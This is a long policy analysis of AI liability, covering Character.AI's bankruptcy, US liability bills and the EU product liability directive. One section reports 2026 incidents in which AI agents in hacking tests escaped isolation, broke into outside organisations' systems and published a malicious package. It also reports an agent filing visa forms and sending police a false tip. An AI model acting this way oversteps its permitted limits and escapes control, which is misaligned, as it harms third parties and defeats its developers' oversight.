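In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI that brought the company's founders, who had once worked at Google, and dozens of their staff to Google. Garcia sued a few weeks later, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Press reports at the time said that much of the money went to buy out Character.AI's investors. Creditors can sometimes recover money that a company paid to its owners while it was too weak to meet its debts. The federal rule covers only payments made within two years before a bankruptcy, and the deal was slightly older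 than that, but state laws commonly allow four years.

By 2026 the company was worth far less, as the figures for the bankruptcy and the December auction show.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Assets stated at filing | $50 million to $100 million |
| Debts stated at filing | More than $50 million |
| Disney's winning bid for a licence and certain legal claims | $20 million |
| Winning bid for the app, brand and AI models | Over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash |

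The first figure comes from a CNN report in Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and the second from Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company announced the bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports the cash portion.

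Disney had opened the bidding. A year earlier it had ordered Character.AI to stop using its characters, and in September 2026 it hired the company's chief executive. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which won the app, was formed in November 2026 with backing from the investment firm Octave Advisors. It had first offered $10 million, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

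### What claimants may recover

A bankruptcy filing automatically freezes lawsuits against the company. Its remaining money goes first to lenders whose loans are secured by its property, then to the costs of the bankruptcy and to certain debts such as recent wages. Injured people then share what is left with unpaid suppliers, in proportion to what each is owed.

Together the two bids include at most $44.7 million in cash. If $25 million remained for ordinary creditors and $50 million was owed to suppliers and other businesses, a family's payment would depend on how many other injured people made valid claims.

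| Value of all valid injury claims | Paid per dollar owed | A family owed $1 million receives |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 42 cents | $417,000 |
| $100 million | 17 cents | $167,000 |
| $500 million | 5 cents | $45,000 |

The first two amounts are guesses, because nobody yet knows what the case will cost or how many claims will arrive. Insurance could add money. The five families who settled in January are probably better off than later claimants. Bankruptcy courts can usually reclaim payments to ordinary creditors only if the company made them in the 90 days before filing, so a family paid in the spring should keep its money. A family still waiting for an instalment from the company would have to claim it alongside the other creditors. Google is solvent, and the freeze doesn't normally protect other defendants, so future claimants have good reason to sue Google as well.

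People with injury claims will find it harder to sue the app's next owner. The court-approved *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as the law allows. The app could therefore keep the same characters and models under an owner that owes nothing for past injuries.

Most users may never hear that they need to act. The company told the court that it had about 163 million past and present users, that it did not regard them as creditors, and that even emailing them all would cost too much. It proposed to inform them through its blog and app instead (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*).

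Bankruptcy courts set a deadline for claims, which can override the extra time that children get to sue. A Californian who was harmed at 14 in 2025 could normally sue until 2031, but might have to file a claim in the bankruptcy by 2027. A judge can excuse a late claim for good reason, but the money may be gone by then.

### The states and the chat records

Two days after the filing, 40 state attorneys general submitted a notice warning the court of unresolved safety and privacy problems and reserving the right to oppose any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states had been negotiating with the company but had not reached an agreement. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists the conditions they wanted to impose on a buyer, including proper age checks, the removal of characters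 that pose as doctors or therapists, and a chance for every user to delete their data before a sale. Kentucky had already sued the company and its founders in January. The freeze doesn't stop a state from enforcing its consumer laws, but it generally stops the state from collecting money.

Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported that the company's first draft contract for selling the app contained none of the states' nine conditions. By late November, 42 attorneys general were asking the court to stop the auction of users' chats. The auction involved more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. According to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, the records included conversations about self-harm and the risk scores Character.AI had assigned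 to users it flagged. The company later said that no accounts belonging to under-18s would go to the buyer, but the states had warned that it had probably recorded many children as adults.

Those chats and risk scores are also the best evidence an injured user could have. Companies must preserve records for lawsuits they know about, but that duty doesn't protect a teenager who hasn't yet sued. If Character Technologies deletes the children's accounts as it closes down, many of those teenagers won't be able to prove what the characters wrote. A user who accepts the states' offer of deletion would also give up that proof, perhaps without realising it. The court could prevent this by ordering an independent custodian to keep a sealed copy that only the user or the user's family could open.

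### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A company is judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages a court might award. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this leaves injured people unpaid and also weakens the company's reasons to be careful. Suppose a start-up has $50 million and its product has a one in ten chance of causing $500 million of harm. A $20 million safeguard would remove the risk. The expected harm is $50 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. But the start-up can't lose more than the $50 million it has, so its own expected loss is only $5 million, and it saves money by going without. A company with $1 billion would buy the safeguard.

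Strict liability would not change this calculation, because it makes a company responsible for more harm without giving it more money. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged risky companies more, and an industry fund that collected money before a company failed might also help. Companies with outside investors also care about their reputation and raising more money, so they often take more care than this calculation suggests. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in late 2025, when it was losing millions of dollars a month.

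### People who fall ill after the money is shared out

Asbestos companies faced a harder version of the problem because most of the people they had harmed were not yet ill. Johns-Manville, the largest American manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 with about 16,500 lawsuits against it and many more to come. The judge appointed a lawyer to represent people who would fall ill later. The company then put money and shares into a trust, which took over the claims and started paying in 1988.

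The trust nearly ran out of cash within two years because it paid early claimants in full and claims came much faster than expected. From 1995 it paid 10% of each claim's value, and in 2001 it cut this to 5%. At that rate, a patient with mesothelioma, which the trust valued at $350,000, received $17,500. The cut was harsh, but it kept money for people not yet diagnosed.

In 1994, Congress added a version of this arrangement to bankruptcy law, but only for asbestos claims. A court can send all present and future claims to a trust if someone independent represents future claimants, at least 75% of current claimants vote for the plan, and the trust will treat similar claims in much the same way whenever they arrive. By 2010 there were 60 asbestos trusts. The Government Accountability Office found that they had paid $17.5 billion, and that the typical trust paid 25% of a claim's value.

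The judge in the Character.AI case could still appoint a representative for future claimants, as courts have done in bankruptcies over other products. But the representative would need to know roughly how many users will turn out to have been harmed, and that can't be estimated from present research. The asbestos trusts also drew on shares in companies that stayed in business, whereas Character Technologies is selling its business for a single sum.

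Mary Van Brunt's case suggests what may happen to people whose injuries appear after the sale. In 1977 she bought materials for her kitchen from Grossman's, a chain of home-improvement shops that went bankrupt in 1997. Doctors diagnosed her with mesothelioma in 2007. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that her claim dated from her exposure, so the bankruptcy could have wiped it out ten years before her diagnosis. The court sent the case back for a judge to consider whether that would be fair to someone who had no real notice. A Character.AI user who becomes ill in 2029 could also argue that they had no real notice, and a blog post would be weak evidence that they did.

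## AI agents that entered outside computer systems, and the American liability bills of 2025 and 2026

In 2026, AI models that several developers were testing broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests. The developers' own records showed the break-ins, which makes this harm much easier to trace than a death blamed on a chatbot, where families struggle to prove what would have happened without it. Even so, the victims might not recover their losses under existing American law. Members of Congress and campaigners have proposed new liability laws, which differ on who could sue, what they would have to prove and how long they would have to bring a case.

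### What the agents did

Developers test their models' hacking skills on practice targets, partly to learn how dangerous a model is before releasing it. The models in these cases were agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack. By the end of July OpenAI had said that the incident affected more outside organisations than it first reported, including customers of other companies that host AI systems (ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*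 (2026)).

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. At first it didn't know who was responsible, and its staff had to investigate while fighting off the agents. They tried to use a model from a leading American lab, but its safeguards blocked the work, so they turned to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive later thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. On 26 August OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports, but Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed some matters.

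OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and identified three incidents the next day. They dated back to April, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. Anthropic sent notice to the three affected organisations on 27 July but reached only two. It told the public on 30 July. In the most serious case, its model Claude reached a company's database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers before it was taken down. The owners of those computers are victims too, and they may be harder to find than the three organisations.

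The models in Anthropic's tests had been told they had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed the internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the tests with it. Anthropic later gave METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation.

In October Anthropic disclosed that another of its agents had started filling in US visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither action did much damage, because the visa forms were incomplete and the police system treated the tip as spam. But Anthropic told the governments only months later, and it seems to have learned of the events itself shortly before then, according to *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026).

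Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

None of the four developers appears to have announced a payment to anyone affected. The known losses are mostly staff time and the cost of checking and repairing systems. A large company may prefer to absorb these losses rather than sue a business partner. A small firm with the same repair bill would have more reason to sue but less money for a lawsuit.

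### The White House demand

On 9 October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and take "swift, decisive action to remedy any and all harm". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the task force threatened unspecified consequences for companies that did not comply. Kahn described this as the closest the administration had come to requiring anything of the AI companies. Ten days earlier, the companies' executives had signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding".

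Victims had no right to payment under the demand and no way to enforce it. The demand also did little to speed up the slowest part of the process, the developers' discovery of what their agents had done, because a company that hasn't read its logs has nothing to disclose. An order to search old test records by a fixed date would have done more for people who did not know they had been attacked.

The administration wants liability to take the place of new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate". That policy can work only if victims can win under existing law and learn of the harm in time to sue.

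### What late disclosure does to a filing deadline

Suppose an agent enters a small company's system in April 2026 and copies its customer records without leaving any obvious sign. State law gives victims two years to sue. The table shows what happens if the developer tells the company after 3 months, roughly as Anthropic did, or after 30 months.

| Start of the two years | Developer tells the victim in July 2026 | Developer tells the victim in October 2028 |
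|---|---|---|
| The intrusion | The company must sue by April 2028, 21 months after hearing | The claim expired six months earlier |
| Discovery | The company must sue by July 2028 | The company must sue by October 2030 |

Many courts extend the deadline to sue if the defendant hid what it did. That may not help here, because a developer that hasn't yet noticed an intrusion hasn't hidden it. Without a discovery rule, a company that examines its logs slowly could escape liability without acting dishonestly.

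Under a discovery rule, the time limit for suing can also start too early. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, gives victims two years to sue, counted from the act or from discovering the damage. In *Sewell v. Bernardin* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the two years began when a woman discovered she couldn't get into her email account, even though she didn't yet know who had broken in. The judges accepted that identifying a hacker could take longer than two years. Hugging Face learned within a week whose agents had attacked it, but only because OpenAI came forward.

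The best rule for these cases would start the time limit for suing when the victim knows, or should know, both that it was harmed and who was responsible. Even that rule depends on the developer keeping its records. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation group Apollo Research, urged senators in September to require companies to preserve their agents' written reasoning, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). His aim was to let people track what agents do, but the same records would show a victim where an attack came from.

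### Gaps in the existing law

A victim who sues in time still has to fit the claim into laws written for people. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof of intent, and if an agent breaks into a system against its developer's wishes, there may be no human who intended the break-in. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, as saying that an agent could commit acts that would be criminal if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

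Negligence doesn't require intent. A claim over Anthropic's tests might succeed, because leaving a hacking test connected to the internet looks careless. OpenAI could argue that it had isolated its agents with reasonable care and that they got out anyway. Courts are also reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, which could defeat a claim for the cost of checking a system if the intrusion caused no physical damage.

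Whom to sue is also in dispute, because the developer builds the model but the customer decides what to do with it. Courts have decided few cases that divide the blame between them. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said at the September hearing that ordinary tort law could adapt to such cases, but he also encouraged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

### Four proposals compared

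In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* summary lists claims for defective design, missing warnings, broken promises about the product, and unreasonably dangerous products. The bill would cover harm that happened before it became law, so it could apply to the 2026 incidents.

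Although the bill is labelled as product liability, many claimants would still have to argue about whether the developer took reasonable care. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill, quotes a clause that makes developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care". US product law had already moved in this direction. Since 1998, the American Law Institute's guidance for judges has tested a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes this test as closer to negligence than to strict liability.

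Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a nearly 300-page draft released in March 2026, combines AI liability with rules on copyright, children's safety and political bias. Its liability clauses resemble those of the AI LEAD Act, according to the summary in Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for physical, financial, reputational and psychological harm. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", the claimant would not have to show that a safer one existed. This would help someone suing over a new kind of model, for which a safer design may not exist yet.

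The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on powerful AI, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, as a model law for state legislatures. The act would make the developers of the largest models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The threshold is 100 deaths, substantial injury to 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage can be added up over 12 months. The claimant would not have to prove a defect, and the developer could not argue that the model had acted unexpectedly.

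Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc adds that a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care.

| | AI LEAD Act | Trump America AI Act | ARCH Act | CLAIM Act |
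|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Injured people and businesses, individually or as a class, and federal and state attorneys general | Injured people, with public enforcement of some duties | Anyone who suffers catastrophic harm, individually or as a class, and the state attorney general | Third parties whom an AI agent harms |
| What they must prove | A defect, a missing warning or a broken warranty, and that it caused the harm | Negligence, a defect or a broken warranty, and cause | That a frontier model caused harm above the threshold | That the agent caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless |
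| Deadline | Four years from discovering the harm and its cause, with possible extra time for children | Not in Barnes & Thornburg's summary | Six years from discovering the injury | None in press reports |
| Caps and waivers | Contracts can't waive rights or unreasonably limit liability | Same as the AI LEAD Act | No cap on damages. Contracts can't limit liability or force arbitration | None in press reports |
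| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced, not passed | Discussion draft | Model for states | Discussion draft |

The ARCH Act allows six years to sue and the AI LEAD Act four, but the longer period can end first because the two start from different events. Suppose a hospital notices an intrusion in July 2026, and a developer finds in July 2033 that its own agent was responsible. Under the ARCH Act, the hospital's time would have run out in July 2032, unless a court read "injury" to include knowing its source. Under the AI LEAD Act, the hospital could sue until July 2037, provided it could not reasonably have identified the cause sooner. Neither bill has a general repose period.

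The bans on waivers would matter most to families with claims against chatbot companies, because companies have tried to send those claims to private arbitration. They would matter less to Hugging Face or the owners of the 15 computers, who didn't know about the test and never agreed to its terms.

### Which proposals would cover the 2026 incidents

The ARCH Act would probably cover none of them. The reported losses are far below $1 billion, nobody died, and Hugging Face would be hard to describe as critical infrastructure. The Act's threshold also creates an all-or-nothing cutoff like the one in the "doubles the risk" test. Under the Act, a developer that caused $900 million in damage would owe nothing, while one that caused $1.1 billion would owe the full amount. Victims of harm below the threshold would keep their ordinary claims.

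When harm is spread across many users, the threshold gives plaintiffs a second thing to prove. By the previous section's estimate, about 72,000 ChatGPT users a year would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect. A 0.14% increase would add 100 deaths, enough to meet the threshold. But no realistic study could detect so small an effect, and a family would still have to show that its own relative was one of the 100.

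The AI LEAD Act sets no minimum level of harm, but it is built around products that somebody uses. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes one of the Act's claims as covering dangerous defects present when the developer deploys the system. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased experiment, so OpenAI could argue that it had not deployed that model. However, the bill also counts as a developer anyone who makes a system for their own commercial use. Congress could settle the point by explicitly covering tests.

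The CLAIM Act seems to fit these cases most closely, since it concerns agents that harm outsiders. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have proposed another bill for the same cases that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal hacking penalties apply. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, described the bill as introduced on 1 October, while Roll Call's report that day called it upcoming. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the bill's civil claims might help fewer victims than ordinary negligence suits would.

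Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on the day OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack. The bill covers agents that shop and manage accounts for consumers, and it would require providers to follow users' instructions and keep auditable records. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't settle who pays when an agent exceeds its authority, for example by booking a far more expensive hotel than the user wanted.

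A federal law could also override the state laws that the Future of Life Institute hopes to see. A Senate draft from September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would suspend state AI laws for three years, judging by the title of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The AI LEAD Act would instead let states keep stronger protections. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

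### The case for strict liability

The law already applies strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. Kahn gives the example of a tiger, whose owner must compensate anyone it hurts, however good the cage was. The Future of Life Institute argues that developing the largest AI models belongs in the same category, because reasonable care can't remove the risk and a few companies profit from taking it.

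Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) also argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence about design and safety decisions is held inside the developers' labs. The agent incidents support this. Everything that Anthropic's victims could have used to prove carelessness was in Anthropic's records of 141,006 test runs, and one of the affected organisations was hard to contact.

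The economist Steven Shavell also argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that negligence makes companies careful but doesn't affect how much of a risky activity they do. Suppose a developer plans 1,000 hacking tests, each worth $300 to it, and each test still causes an average of $500 of harm to outsiders after every reasonable precaution. Under negligence the company owes nothing, so it runs all the tests and gains $300,000 while other people lose $500,000. Under strict liability it would pay for that harm, so it would cancel the tests or find a safer way to do them.

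The argument is strongest for harm to outsiders. Customers can roughly weigh an AI tool's price against its risks before buying it, but the owner of a hacked system has no such choice. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, proposes strict liability for developers when people use AI to attack critical infrastructure or cause harm with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It argues that victims would otherwise have to seek payment from small, hostile groups with little money.

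### Objections and replies

The calculation above leaves out the benefits of testing to everyone else. The 2026 incidents happened during tests meant to show what the models could do, and a developer that pays for every accident might test less. But it would also pay for accidents after release, which are likely to be larger, so it would have a strong reason to keep testing and to isolate its tests better.

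Strict liability could also make companies less willing to look for old incidents. Anthropic found its three intrusions because it chose to search. If a company automatically owed compensation for every intrusion it found, its lawyers might advise against searching again. Negligence law also discourages searching, but less, since the company could still win in court. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring companies to search their test logs regularly and penalizing late reports.

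Open models are the hardest case for these bills because a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't monitor users or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The ARCH Act would make the developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of versions that others build from it, for five years after release. If the bill passed, many developers might stop publishing powerful models.

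Supporters can reply that a developer that can't control a dangerous product has more reason to hesitate before releasing it. The five-year limit and the word "foreseeable" also give open developers some protection. But Hugging Face defended itself with an open model after a closed one refused to help. Strict liability would make developers pay for attacks that their open models made possible without paying them for attacks that the models stopped, so it could discourage releases that do more good than harm. This is a good reason to confine strict liability for open models to extreme harm, as the ARCH Act does. American courts would also struggle to collect from a foreign developer such as Z.ai. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits, but they might still not pay.

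Insurance is also difficult because insurers set prices from past losses, and there are few from AI agents. The Future of Life Institute says a single failure could cause losses larger than any insurer can absorb. Its proposed law doesn't require developers to carry insurance, and it couldn't ensure that victims are paid in full after a loss that large. Still, under negligence the victims might receive nothing. Strict liability is also simpler to insure in one respect, because the insurer doesn't have to predict what a court will consider reasonable care.

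Critics also fear the cost to small firms. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas, argued that a patchwork of state liability rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage, and Weil (2025) answers him in *The Case for AI Liability*. The ARCH Act largely spares small firms because it applies only to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run, and it exempts the businesses that use their models. The AI LEAD Act is much broader, covering almost anyone who designs or substantially modifies an AI system, whatever their size.

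It would also make a business that uses an AI system pay in full if the developer is insolvent or out of reach. A dental practice might have to pay for harm caused by dangerous advice from an assistant whose developer, a start-up, had gone bankrupt. The practice could claim the money back from the start-up, but the start-up might be unable to pay. The rule would protect injured people from failures like Character.AI's by moving the loss to a customer that may have been just as unable to foresee it.

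The ARCH Act has the opposite weakness. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If a test like that caused a catastrophe, the Act would hold Anthropic liable and exempt the organisation that ran the test, although victims could still sue that organisation under other laws. Developers facing such a rule might sell fewer models to outsiders, and Kahn warns that they might move into their customers' businesses instead.

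Some scholars would rather improve negligence than replace it. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, offers a qualified defence of negligence for the large general-purpose models that underlie most current AI systems, partly because it is the most flexible claim. Courts can ask what a careful developer would have done about a new risk without Congress having to anticipate it. That flexibility is an advantage where a model's benefits and harms fall on the same users, but it is a less persuasive reason to rely on negligence for hacking tests, where the developer and the public benefit and the harm falls on whoever is attacked.

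### Proposals to protect developers from lawsuits

Other members of Congress want less liability for AI developers. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products at work. A developer would first have to publish a description of the model and its main design specifications, according to PYMNTS. The protection would not cover fraud or knowing misrepresentation, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki.

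Suppose a radiologist uses an AI tool that misses a tumour. The patient could sue the radiologist, who has insurance and is trained to question the tool. But if a careful radiologist would also have trusted it, the patient would probably lose that claim and couldn't sue the developer either. The rule would give professionals better information about their tools but weaken the developer's financial incentive to correct errors that professionals can't spot. It would not affect the agent incidents, because no professional was using the models for a client.

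A proposal in the 2025 federal budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate Commerce Committee argued in a critique that it would block lawsuits over deaths caused by self-driving cars or medical AI, "no matter how avoidable the harm was", because the Supreme Court counts injury claims under state law as a form of regulation. The proposal exempted laws that apply to AI and other products alike, so its effect on ordinary negligence claims was uncertain. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

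When Congress protected vaccine makers from lawsuits in 1986, it created a compensation programme in the same Act. It has also protected makers of pandemic products, with a much weaker scheme that still offers some payment. Neither the RISE Act nor the ten-year ban included a fund for the people who would have lost the right to sue.

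## The European Union's product liability law: easier proof and long deadlines

The US Congress is still debating bills on AI liability, but the European Union (EU) already has a law. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) makes companies strictly liable for harm caused by defective products, including software and AI systems. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. Claimants must still prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but courts can order a company to hand over evidence and can sometimes presume the defect or the link. The EU dropped a second proposal that would have helped people sue for negligence.

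### Which products and which companies

Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive also covers free chatbots that a company supplies as part of its business. It exempts open-source software that people develop or supply non-commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

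EU product liability law doesn't count information as a product, so chatbot companies may argue that it doesn't cover harmful answers. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the old directive to an Austrian newspaper column about treating aches with grated horseradish. The column mistakenly told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A claimant against a chatbot company could reply that the fault lay in the software's design rather than its answers, a distinction Judge Conway drew in the Garcia case against Character.AI.

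Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so the companies that AI agents hacked in 2026 could not have used it. A person injured by an app can sue its maker. If a defective component, such as the underlying AI model, caused the harm, they can also sue the component's maker. Each maker is liable for the full amount.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the company that stored and shipped the product is liable. A shop that can't name a responsible EU company or its own supplier within a month becomes liable itself. Most of these rules suit physical goods, so someone who signs up for an AI service on an American company's website may have no importer or shop to sue.

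A company can't limit its liability by contract. A Texas mother said Character.AI had invoked a term capping damages at $100, and such a term would have no effect under the EU law. The company also can't pay less because someone else, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. A court can reduce the award if the injured person was careless, for example by ignoring a security update.

### Which losses count

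| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Psychological harm | Yes, if it is medically recognised and certified, and could require treatment |
| Damage to property | Yes, except the product itself and property used only for work |
| Deleted or corrupted data | Yes, unless the person also uses the data for work |
| Financial loss without any of the above | No |
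| Discrimination | No |
| Breaches of privacy, including leaked data | No |

A claimant with a covered injury can recover medical costs and lost income. National law determines whether they can also recover for pain and suffering. The 1985 directive let countries cap a company's total liability for injuries from identical defects at €70 million or more, but the new directive bans caps.

These limits exclude many of the people in earlier sections. The Dutch parents could not claim for a discriminatory risk score, or for savings they lost repaying childcare benefit. An illustrator who loses commissions to AI has no claim, and neither does someone who sends money to a thief using a cloned voice. To claim, Allan Brooks, who spent three weeks convinced that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics, would need a doctor to certify a recognised illness.

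### Getting the company's records

Suppose a woman in Hamburg with diabetes uses an insulin pump whose software learns from her blood sugar readings. One night the pump gives her far too much insulin and she suffers brain damage. She sues the maker, and her hospital records are enough to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it holds.

The judge limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by restricting who attends a hearing or sees a document. The judge can also require the maker to present the evidence in a form the claimant can understand, even if that means compiling new documents. The maker can ask for the claimant's evidence in return, such as her record of meals.

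Seema Misra, the British subpostmaster, asked repeatedly for Horizon's records before a jury convicted her in 2010. The directive would not cover her criminal case, but a civil claimant in her position would now have a right to ask a court for the records. The directive doesn't harmonise the rules on evidence held by third parties or on disclosure before a lawsuit begins.

A company cannot disclose logs it never kept, so the court presumes a defect if EU or national law required the product to have a means of recording its operation and it had none. The EU's AI Act includes logging rules for high-risk systems, but a 2026 amendment delayed a core part of the Act, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

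### When a court presumes a defect or a cause

The directive has five routes to a presumption, and the defendant can rebut any of them.

| The court presumes | If |
|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to disclose |
| A defect | The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| A defect | The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances |
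| The causal link | The product is defective and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with that defect |
| A defect, the causal link, or both | Despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving it, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that it is likely |

The woman in Hamburg might persuade the court that the overdose was an obvious malfunction. If not, she could use the rule for complex cases. The maker's logs show how much insulin the pump gave but not why its software set that dose. She has to argue that proving a defect is excessively difficult, but she doesn't have to prove the difficulty or explain how the software works. Her blood sugar readings were normal that evening, so a software error is the likely explanation, and the court presumes a defect. It can then presume that the defect caused her brain damage, because such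 damage is a typical result of a severe insulin overdose. The maker could still win by showing that she had entered an upcoming large meal into the pump and then gone to bed without eating.

How much this rule helps depends on the country. A German judge must normally be convinced of a fact, so showing that it is merely likely is much easier. Irish courts already decide on the balance of probabilities, so the rule changes little there if "likely" means more than 50%.

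It also does little for diffuse harm. For each of the 130 patients in the first section's example, there was a 23% chance that the product caused the harm. That isn't likely in any ordinary sense, so all of them would still lose under this rule.

The rule about typical damage could help them more, if they could prove a defect. The article refers to damage typically consistent with the defect, and all 130 illnesses might meet that test. The directive's introduction, however, refers to damage "typically caused by" the defect, judged mainly from similar cases. The product caused only 30 of the 130 illnesses, so on that reading the rule would help nobody. National courts, and eventually the Court of Justice, will have to choose between the two readings.

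One successful claim could make later ones easier. The directive's introduction suggests that a court should be able to treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. Courts might extend this to everyone who used the same version of an AI model. Countries must also publish appeal judgments in cases brought under the directive, which would help claimants find similar cases.

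The directive doesn't say how much evidence a defendant needs to rebut a presumption. France defeated most nuclear test victims' claims with dose estimates that the victims couldn't check, but under the directive a claimant can demand the records behind the company's analysis. In a case like Adam Raine's, the company would probably rely on the user's messages about earlier suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI has done in California.

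### Defects that nobody could have found

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider how the company could expect people, including children, to use the product, and whether the product can keep learning after release. A company can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect in a warning. A company that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

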